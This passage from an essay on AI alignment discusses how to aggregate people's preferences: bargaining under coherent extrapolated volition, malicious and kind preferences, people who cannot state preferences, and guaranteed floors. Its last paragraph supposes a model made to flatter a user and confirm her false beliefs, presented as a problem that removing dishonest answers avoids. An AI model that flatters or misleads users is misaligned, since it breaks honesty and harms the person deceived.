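Bargaining can reward such wishes even more. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *coherent extrapolated volition* proposes an AI that does what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In one version, delegates negotiate for everyone, knowing that if they disagree, a randomly chosen person's wish may decide the outcome. Cederborg points out that this gives the most power to people who want to do the most harm. Suppose one of a hundred people wants an outcome that the others rate at −1,000. A 1 percent chance of it means an average loss of 10 for each of them, so each would give up as much as 10 to change his mind. If he wanted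 something they rated at −10,000, each would give up as much as 100.

Harsanyi himself left sadism, envy and malice out of the sum, and a designer can leave them out of a person's benchmark too. But choices often don't reveal motives, so the system may mistake an unusual taste for malice. The first round of Kosoy's bargaining avoids judging motives by ignoring all preferences about other people's experiences. This means that kind preferences, such as a parent's wish for a child to be healthy, are also ignored until the second round.

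A simpler safeguard is to set a basic level of safety and freedom for everyone first, and to calculate each person's floor only from outcomes that respect it. A person who wants to hurt others then has no claim to an outcome that does so. This requires someone to define the basic level without relying on preferences.

### People who cannot say what they want

An infant or a person with advanced dementia can't rate bundles or compare responses. A guarantee based on reported preferences therefore gives them nothing, but neither does a total of reported utilities. A relative or guardian can answer for them, but may report their own preferences instead. A fixed standard of food, safety and care is more reliable for the things everyone needs.

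Heitzig and Potham's measure also works without reports, and their AI would give high priority to someone with very few options. But the measure could leave out much of what matters to that person. Relief from pain or the company of a familiar nurse may greatly improve her life without increasing the number of goals she can reach.

### Are preferences the right measure?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea that aligning AI means satisfying preferences, whether of one person or of many. It argues that people construct preferences from deeper reasons and values, and that some values can't be compared on a single scale. A person may not have decided how much honesty she would give up for kindness until someone makes her choose. Annotators may also be judging which response meets a particular standard, such as politeness, rather than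 which one they prefer overall.

"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that each AI system should follow standards that suit its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. Like Scanlon's test, this approach relies on what people could agree to instead of what would maximize a sum. But the negotiators would still have to decide what happens when a standard serves most users well and one badly. They could include a floor in their answer and treat that user's preferences as evidence of how well the standard serves her.

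Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, don't trust negotiation either, because people with harmful values could write those values into the agreement. They want developers to train AI for competence within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to let it adapt to people's differing values only within them. They call this a floor, but it applies to the system's conduct and doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum outcome. A model could be accurate, honest and lawful with everyone and still be much less useful to Rosa than to others.

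The two kinds of floor can work together. Suppose a user most enjoys answers that flatter her and confirm her false beliefs. If her benchmark includes such answers, a high enough floor could require the model to mislead her. The developer can prevent this by removing dishonest answers first and calculating her benchmark from what remains. Her guaranteed minimum is then lower than her raw preferences would give her, and the developer has to be able to justify that to her.
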